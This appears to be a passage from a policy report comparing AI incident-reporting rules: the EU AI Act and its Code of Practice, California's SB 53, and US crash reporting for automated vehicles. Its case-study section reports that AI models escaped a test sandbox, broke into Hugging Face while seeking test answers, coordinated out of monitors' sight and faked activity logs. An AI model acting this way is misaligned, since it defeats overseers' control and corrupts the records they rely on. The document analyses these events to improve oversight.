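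A common form would make these reports much easier to compare. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the draft template that accompanied the guidance as having five sections, beginning with administrative information, system data and the incident itself. The system data would be a clear improvement for researchers over SB 53, whose form does not have to name the model.

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published only a draft on September 26, as it announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until November 7. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. In the draft, the entry on how the Commission would alert other authorities is a single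 unfinished line.

### What the sectoral carve-out removes

Many companies already have to report failures under their own industry's rules, so Article 73 limits what they must report under the AI Act to avoid duplicate reports. For a high-risk use such as credit scoring, a provider has to report only infringements of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it. The same limit applies to medical devices that contain AI. Article 73 does not apply to some other products.

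The table follows the Commission's draft, updated for the changes of July 2026.

| AI system | What the provider reports under Article 73 | Where other harm goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical device or its safety component | Fundamental rights only | Medical-device authorities |
| Control of electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic or digital infrastructure | Fundamental rights only | Authorities for cybersecurity and critical services |
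| Credit or insurance system from a financial firm | Fundamental rights only | Financial regulators |
| Hiring system from an ordinary software company | All four kinds of harm | – |
| High-risk system in a toy or lift | All four kinds of harm | Possibly a product regulator as well |
| Safety system in a car, aircraft, ship or industrial machine | Nothing | Authorities for that product |

The carve-out removes a good deal of physical harm from the AI record. In the misread scan example from the Commission's guidance, the software is probably a medical device because it analyses medical images, so the patient's injury would be reported to the device authorities and not counted under Article 73. Injuries from diagnostic AI could therefore rise steeply without raising the Article 73 count.

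Infrastructure disruptions are almost entirely left out as well. The European Commission explains at some length when a disruption is irreversible, but then concludes that providers of AI systems used to run infrastructure have to report only rights violations. Its example is an AI system that decides where to cut power during a shortage. The provider would report discrimination if the system used a proxy for household income and repeatedly cut off poorer areas, but if the system destroyed a substation, the report would go elsewhere.

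That reading may be broader than the law allows. Article 73 ties the exemption to *providers* that are subject to equivalent duties, while the draft applies it to whole sectors. A software company that sells a control system to a water utility might have no duty under the cybersecurity or critical-services rules, because those rules cover the utility. The utility would report the failure, quite possibly without identifying AI as the cause. Under the draft's reading, the software company would not have to report it under the AI Act either.

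The underlying events could still appear in other records. Under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, for instance, operators send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. But neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance requires the authorities that receive these reports to mark the ones in which AI played a part, so somebody would have to read thousands of outage reports to find them.

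The remaining record is strongest on discrimination and other rights violations, and it covers physical harm only from a limited set of products and uses. It cannot serve as a general index of harm from AI in Europe, but it is still valuable because no American reporting duty described in the previous section would produce anything similar.

### What Article 55 requires for the most capable models

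Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the *AI Office*, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue.

Article 55 requires these providers to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must do so "without undue delay", and must also inform national authorities where appropriate. The article doesn't set a deadline in days or list the fields a report must include. It also doesn't define a serious incident for a model, and the definition in Article 3(49) covers only AI systems.

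The *Code of Practice* (2025), which has been in its final version since July 10, 2025, fills in most of this. It is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9, in the chapter on safety and security, deals with serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines:

| Event | Initial report |
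| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day category has no equivalent in Article 3(49). It includes thefts of model weights in which nobody is hurt, which SB 53's weights category excludes.

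The Code would probably also cover a user's suicide that a chatbot had encouraged, another case that SB 53 probably doesn't cover. The provider needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model contributed to the death, but it still has to find out about the death. Commitment 9 also applies throughout a model's life, including before release. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents.

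Providers that follow the Code report nine items, to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a *root cause analysis*, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
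9. related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses

The initial report must include the first seven of the nine items. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report with all nine items within 60 days after that. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

This record is far more detailed than California's four fields. With enough reports, the AI Office could work out how often safeguards failed, which models were involved and whether the same causes recurred. The root cause analysis is probably the most useful item, since it would help separate a model that misbehaved on its own from one that a criminal deliberately manipulated. Most of the nine answers are likely to be free text, though, so officials would have to sort them into categories before counting them.

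The Commission published its template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). As act legal notes, one would expect a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An incident that takes 12 weeks to resolve could produce an initial report, two or three updates and a final report, so counting each report as an incident would turn one incident into four or five. The Code also lets a provider group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, which could make the count too low. The AI Office could avoid both problems by giving each incident its own number.

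Near misses appear only as background to a serious incident that has already happened. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A model that leaked a little personal data from each of 10,000 users might therefore never trigger a report, even if the total harm was considerable. That would depend largely on whether the provider treated the leaks as one event.

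Article 55 still requires a provider that has not signed the Code to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, but the provider can demonstrate compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's five-day and four-week deadlines and its list of nine items do not bind such a provider directly. It could argue that it needed three weeks to investigate a theft of weights, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that delay was undue, probably using the Code as a benchmark. For statistics, this probably means that reports from non-signatories arrive later and with different contents.

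### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for products such as toys and lifts.

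The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The duty to report serious incidents has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026, though it may not compel anyone to do anything.

The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider has a high-risk system to report on. The postponed sections also contain deployers' duty to inform providers. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For now, that exemption covers every hiring system on sale.

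**Article 73 therefore almost certainly does not require any provider to file a report in December 2026.** The Omnibus does not say this explicitly, and a court could in theory interpret the unchanged date differently. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also treats the obligations for listed uses as starting in December 2027. New general-purpose models, by contrast, have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

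The exemption for older systems will affect the data for years. It covers a type of system, not just individual copies. If a provider sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without taking on the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

Suppose 1,000 hiring systems are in use, 20 of them have a serious incident each year, and providers report every incident the law covers. If the rules cover a tenth of the systems in 2028, authorities can expect about two reports that year. If replacements and redesigns bring coverage to 60% by 2031, authorities can expect about 12. Reports would rise sixfold even though hiring systems had become no more dangerous. To correct for this, authorities would need a count of covered systems, perhaps from the EU's planned database of high-risk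 systems.

The Omnibus also removed industrial machinery from the scope of Article 73, although the 2025 draft guidance still lists it as covered. The Commission must add comparable requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Incidents with AI-controlled machines may therefore be reported under that regulation instead.

Providers of high-risk systems now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities if the Office supervises the system. Under the amended Article 75, the Office supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise systems built on a provider's own model if the systems belong to certain sensitive categories, including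 regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, it would report to the AI Office. If a German start-up sold a similar tool based on the same OpenAI model, it would report to a national authority. The AI Office has to pass on the relevant information, but only to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the provider's representative was in Ireland and the tool had rejected applicants in Poland, the Irish authority would get the information and the Polish one might not. A researcher who counted incidents from national files would then undercount those in Poland.

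### From a biased hiring system to the authority's file

The following case is invented. In January 2028, after the high-risk rules have taken effect, a Dutch software company launches a tool that screens applications for shop and warehouse jobs. The tool uses another firm's general-purpose model, so national authorities are responsible. A Belgian supermarket chain starts using the tool on February 1.

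On March 6, an analyst in the chain's personnel department finds that the tool has passed 600 of 2,000 men (30%) but only 240 of 2,000 women (12%). The women appear equally qualified. Nobody has complained, and without the analyst's check the difference could have gone unnoticed for years.

The chain informs the Dutch company the next day. If the deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware, as the Commission's draft assumes, the company has until March 22 to report. Its engineers find that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women who applied. Its lawyers must decide whether this is an infringement on a large scale. The draft guidance lists recruitment systems that exclude people by gender as an example, so they advise the company to report. It files an initial report with the Belgian authority on March 17 and the complete report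 in April.

The authority must notify the Commission and inform the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, which here would include an equality body. If the employer had been a public hospital, the authority would probably also have an assessment of the tool's likely effects on fundamental rights. Uuk explains that certain deployers will have to prepare such an assessment before use and notify the authority of the results.

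By the end of April, the file might contain the facts below. They combine what Article 73 requires the provider to establish with what the authority would need to act on the report. The final template may arrange them differently.

| Fact in the file | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Provider | The Dutch software company, with a contact person |
| Deployer | The Belgian supermarket chain |
| System | Name and version of the screening tool |
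| Intended purpose | Screening applications for shop and warehouse jobs |
| Place | Belgium |
| Period of the incident | February 1 to March 6, 2028 |
| Date of awareness | Deployer: March 6; provider: March 7 |
| Dates of reports | Initial: March 17; complete: April 21 |
| What happened | The tool passed 30% of men and 12% of women with similar qualifications |
| Kind of harm | Infringement of EU rules against sex discrimination |
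| People affected | About 360 women who would have passed at the men's rate |
| Causal link | The tool marked down gaps in employment |
| Risk assessment | Other customers with the same version may have the same problem |
| Corrective action | Provider removed the rule; chain reviewed the rejected applications |
| Authority's response | Informed the equality body and notified the Commission |

The file has an unusually good denominator because the chain knows how many men and women applied, but the file covers only one customer. If the Dutch company then found the same fault at employers in France and Spain, the case would probably become a widespread infringement, with a two-day reporting deadline. The company would also have to report to the authorities in those countries, and the Commission could receive three notifications about one faulty rule.

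## One incident under several laws: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured the models' hacking ability, and the models were looking for the test's answers. The breach injured nobody and, as far as outsiders can tell, did little financial damage.

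California's emergency office, Cal OES, concluded that the breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required that. The breach is therefore included in Europe's count of incidents but not in California's.

### How the breach became public

Hugging Face made the first public statement on July 16, saying that it had detected a serious breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. It did not yet know whose agent it was. According to the German broadcaster DW, co-founder Clement Delangue later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

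OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on July 21 and identified two models, the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

Two OpenAI employees described the events at a security conference in Las Vegas on August 5. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, their talk revealed that OpenAI's monitoring had missed how the models were coordinating with one another. Staff noticed only about two months later, because of an unrelated outage.

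Late in the month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board agents were using, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily, but it limited what they could examine. They covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. As a result, the investigation produced good evidence about the models' behaviour but very little about the company's. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI,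 told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

Meanwhile, other developers disclosed similar events. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta reported a break-in of its own. In September, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

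### Was it a critical safety incident in California?

Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm of a scale or kind that the breach did not cause, which left only the deception category. Within days of OpenAI's statement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

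The first question was whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which might qualify. But Arnold and Llerena thought the models could also have been simply using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

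The faked activity logs make this condition much easier to meet, since a false log is meant to deceive whoever is monitoring the system. But even counting from July 21, SB 53's 15-day reporting period ended on August 5, about three weeks before METR and Redwood published the finding. OpenAI could perhaps argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it learned of the logs. Either way, the evidence needed to decide whether the breach was reportable came from an investigation that the law did not require. Arnold and Llerena object to this circularity, in which the trigger for reporting requires information that reports are supposed to produce.

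Next, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is narrower than KQED's description, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

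A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April would be harder to classify. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. If it had deceived Anthropic in the process, the company could have relied on the exception for the escape the researcher requested, but would have had a much weaker case for applying it to the internet route.

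The last condition, that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Autonomous hacking skills raise the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models. It could reasonably be argued that the breach met the condition anyway, because it involved two of the kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, and lacked only the scale.

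Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His remark does not identify which condition was not met, so it gives other developers little guidance on what they must report. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published, and Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs.

A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible for many incidents. A report on stolen payroll records, for example, would reveal nothing about frontier models, but in this case the company's own models carried out the attack.

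Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was more worried about compliance in general. She told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that nothing at the frontier companies had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. An empty record was therefore expected at first, whether or not companies were complying.

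Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not done. In September, he argued to Mission Local that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Nobody can test that claim, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and auditors do not have to wait for an incident to cross a threshold. Representative Ro Khanna, who had urged the veto, told Mission Local that he did not regret it and preferred federal regulation.

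Even if the breach had qualified, Cal OES might have received a report of only a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know in July: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI, and how quickly it alerted those affected. SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to include any of this.

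### Was it a serious incident in Europe?

Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report the breach under the EU AI Act, but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents. In August, Küsters, of the think tank cep, had thought the duty likely did not cover the breach.

Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and on Article 55, whose reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's test was internal, and the company described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it had never released.

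However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* emphasises this and concludes that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents. That seems the better reading for this breach, because testing a released model is not a pre-release activity. Küsters's argument would be considerably stronger if the unreleased model had acted alone. Accepting it in such cases would leave a large gap in reporting, since developers usually run their most demanding tests on unreleased models.

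OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice in full. The attack best fits the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. The Code's commitments apply before release, but a voluntary code probably can't extend the Act to testing that Article 2(8) excludes.

OpenAI did file a report on the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a news report from the same day, both confirm this. Neither gives the filing date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed without undue delay or met the Code's deadline.

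The record on OpenAI's other incidents is less complete. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, after outside researchers found the posts.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the hijacked German wiki to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported on September 7 that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a filing on the wiki but would not say when it arrived. The same day, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted him as saying only that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported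 the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may have been wrong. A public list of filings giving only the company, event and date would settle the question without revealing anything sensitive.

On September 11, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

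OpenAI gave a milder account. It described the agents' activity as harmless tasks and the retrieval of public information, and could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws. If that is right, the incident may not have been serious enough to report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. This is difficult for the AI Office because OpenAI both judges whether the incident was serious and holds the logs.

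### Who supplied the facts

The table traces the main public facts about these incidents to their origins.

| Fact | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | The victim, July 16 |
| The agent ran on OpenAI's models | OpenAI's voluntary statement, July 21 |
| OpenAI's monitoring missed the models' coordination | OpenAI employees' conference talk, August 5 |
| 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked logs | Outside investigation that OpenAI allowed, late August |
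| Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models entered outside systems | The companies' own statements, July to September |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Researchers and journalists, then OpenAI, by September 5 |
| OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before confirming it | Journalists at Reuters, by September 7 |
| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems | Independent researchers, September 11 |
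| OpenAI filed an EU report on Hugging Face | A filing with the AI Office, whose contents are not public |
| OpenAI's poor safeguards led to the breach (alleged) | California's lawsuit, November |

Through the reporting duties, the public therefore learned only that a report exists. The AI Office may have learned much more, because the Code of Practice calls for a detailed account with a root cause analysis. Everyone else depends on companies, which now decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

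Compulsory investigation could change that. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, listed the topics as security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

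Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), drawing on the same coverage, says that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It is unclear whether the questions about the break-ins were part of the August requests or followed them. On December 6, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

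California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state can subpoena documents in such an investigation, and a lawsuit may bring some of them into open court. Both could reveal how OpenAI itself behaved, which METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. But investigations and lawsuits are slow and expensive, and officials will use them only for a few prominent cases, so they cannot supply regular statistics.

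A reporting rate calculated from these events would be close to meaningless. The AI Office apparently had formal reports on one or two of the three OpenAI incidents, which would make the rate one third or two thirds. But the law may not have required all three reports, and the count includes only incidents that someone outside OpenAI happened to find. KQED cautioned in July that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no incidents, and within two months both Google and Meta had disclosed some.

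Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, a technically skilled company that noticed the attack, stopped it and published an account. A small firm might have done none of these things. The breach revealed a gap in SB 53's reporting trigger, but one case can't show how many other events have fallen outside the trigger for the same reason.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On August 3, Delangue called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had not supported before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

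OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The word "could" is useful because it would cover some near misses. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The German wiki incident probably would not, unless the agents could have reached something confidential, and RubyGems would depend on whether one believed the researchers or OpenAI. The definition would therefore clearly cover only the incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. Outsiders had to uncover the other two.

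Most of the published objections concern OpenAI's motives and the cost to its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. The concern is real, but its effect would be limited if the amendment keeps SB 53's computing threshold, because very few start-ups train models on that scale. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway.

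Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

A broader trigger would avoid some of the problems with OpenAI's wording. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigation of the serious ones. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have spared Hugging Face five days of guessing who the developer was. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour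 or a failed safeguard. They would allow more time for less urgent events and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Such rules would probably produce far more information about events like these, but incidents in combined reports would be hard to count unless each report stated how many it covered.

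## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

It is usually clear whether a car has hit something, so road crashes raise few of the arguments over definitions that followed the Hugging Face breach. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions since 2014. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. These are probably the longest-running compulsory records of incidents involving AI systems that act in public. Outsiders can also calculate crashes per mile driven for one company, Alphabet's robotaxi business Waymo.

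### Who has to report, and when

The federal duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued on June 29, 2021, and served on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency mainly wanted to find defects that might justify a recall, so the data suit investigators better than statisticians. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It binds only the manufacturers and operators on NHTSA's list, which had 106 entries in 2026, and individual owners and drivers have no duty to report.

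The order treats two kinds of system differently. *Driver assistance* at Level 2 of the industry's scale, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to watch the road throughout. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, so they need no human ready to take over when operating within a set area and set conditions.

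Under the order, a crash is a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and two other cars collide. The company has to report the crash only if its system was engaged between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. This window keeps a company from leaving out a crash just because the system switched itself off at the last moment.

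| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A truck tows a vehicle away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
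| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, and notice includes news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified them. A carmaker therefore can't spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies, whereas a developer arguably can under SB 53. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

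Companies fill in an online form whose fields include the vehicle identification number, how the company learned of the crash, what the car was doing beforehand, whether air bags deployed, the worst injury alleged and a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable files, although companies may ask to keep three fields confidential, including parts of the narrative. The files contain far more detail than SB 53's four fields provide, but they give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

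### How the 2025 amendment broke the time series

Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency dropped this requirement to reduce paperwork and concentrate on the reports that had most informed its safety reviews. The agency estimates that the paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The change was a reasonable trade-off for finding defects, but it makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

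Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes every quarter. In 10 of them, the robotaxi hits something. In the other 90, another car hits the robotaxi, and 50 of those cause less than $1,000 of damage and meet none of the other reporting triggers. The company reports all 100 crashes under the old rules but only 50 under the new ones, so its crashes seem to have halved even though its driving hasn't changed. Because another car hit the robotaxi in all the crashes that are no longer reported, the share in which the robotaxi hit something doubles from 10% to 20%. Anyone using that share as a rough guide to fault would think the robotaxis were driving worse.

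The amendment also dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger. Consumer Reports argues in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the department should have strengthened the program instead. Towing is a fairly good sign of a hard impact, so the data probably now omit some serious crashes involving a technology that is in millions of private cars.

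Another, less noticed loss is the monthly report that companies used to file to confirm they had no new crashes or updates. Without it, readers can no longer tell whether a gap in a company's record means it had no crashes that month or failed to report them.

Other changes improved the data but made it harder to compare with earlier data. When several companies know about a crash, only one now has to report it, which reduces duplicates. NHTSA also now sorts crashes in its charts by the system engaged before the crash, rather than by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system. In earlier years, some companies labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and the agency is still working with them to correct the entries. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an earlier amendment that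 changed the definition of "engaged" in May 2023.

Researchers who need a long time series can restrict it to outcomes that every version of the order covers, such as air-bag deployments. Applying the $1,000 threshold to older reports is much harder because they often describe damage only in vague terms such as "minor".

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Each row in the federal file is a report, and several reports can concern the same crash. A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, illustrates how much this matters. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) went through every Level 4 record from July 2021 to December 2024 and identified those they could fairly compare with crashes that human drivers report to the police.

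| Stage of the analysis | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Records in the federal file | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 738 |
| Crashes with a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 105 |
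| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two companies reported the same crash. General Motors owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and both filed a report on every Cruise crash. Waymo and a contractor that supplied its test drivers also both reported crashes in supervised cars. Some of the events that Teoh and colleagues removed were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

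The reduction from 736 to 159 depends on judgement. The researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. Their answers fit the other evidence fairly well. Police involvement appeared in the files for 68% of the crashes they coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow, because three people had to read hundreds of narratives and settle their disagreements.

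Counts are also a poor way to compare companies. A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. Companies whose cars transmit data automatically get notice almost immediately, while a carmaker without such a connection may not learn of a crash until a customer sues, or may never learn of it. The better-informed company then looks more dangerous. Researchers can use the field recording how a company heard about each crash to help spot this problem, but crashes that companies never learned of are still missing from the data.

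Comparing report counts for automated driving and driver assistance is just as misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. Far more cars have driver assistance, but companies report only the more serious crashes involving it and probably miss more of them.

### Where the miles come from

The federal file contains no mileage, and no national rule requires companies to report it. Some mileage data is available from California, where companies testing automated vehicles send annual filings to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Abraham and colleagues took their mileage figures from these filings.

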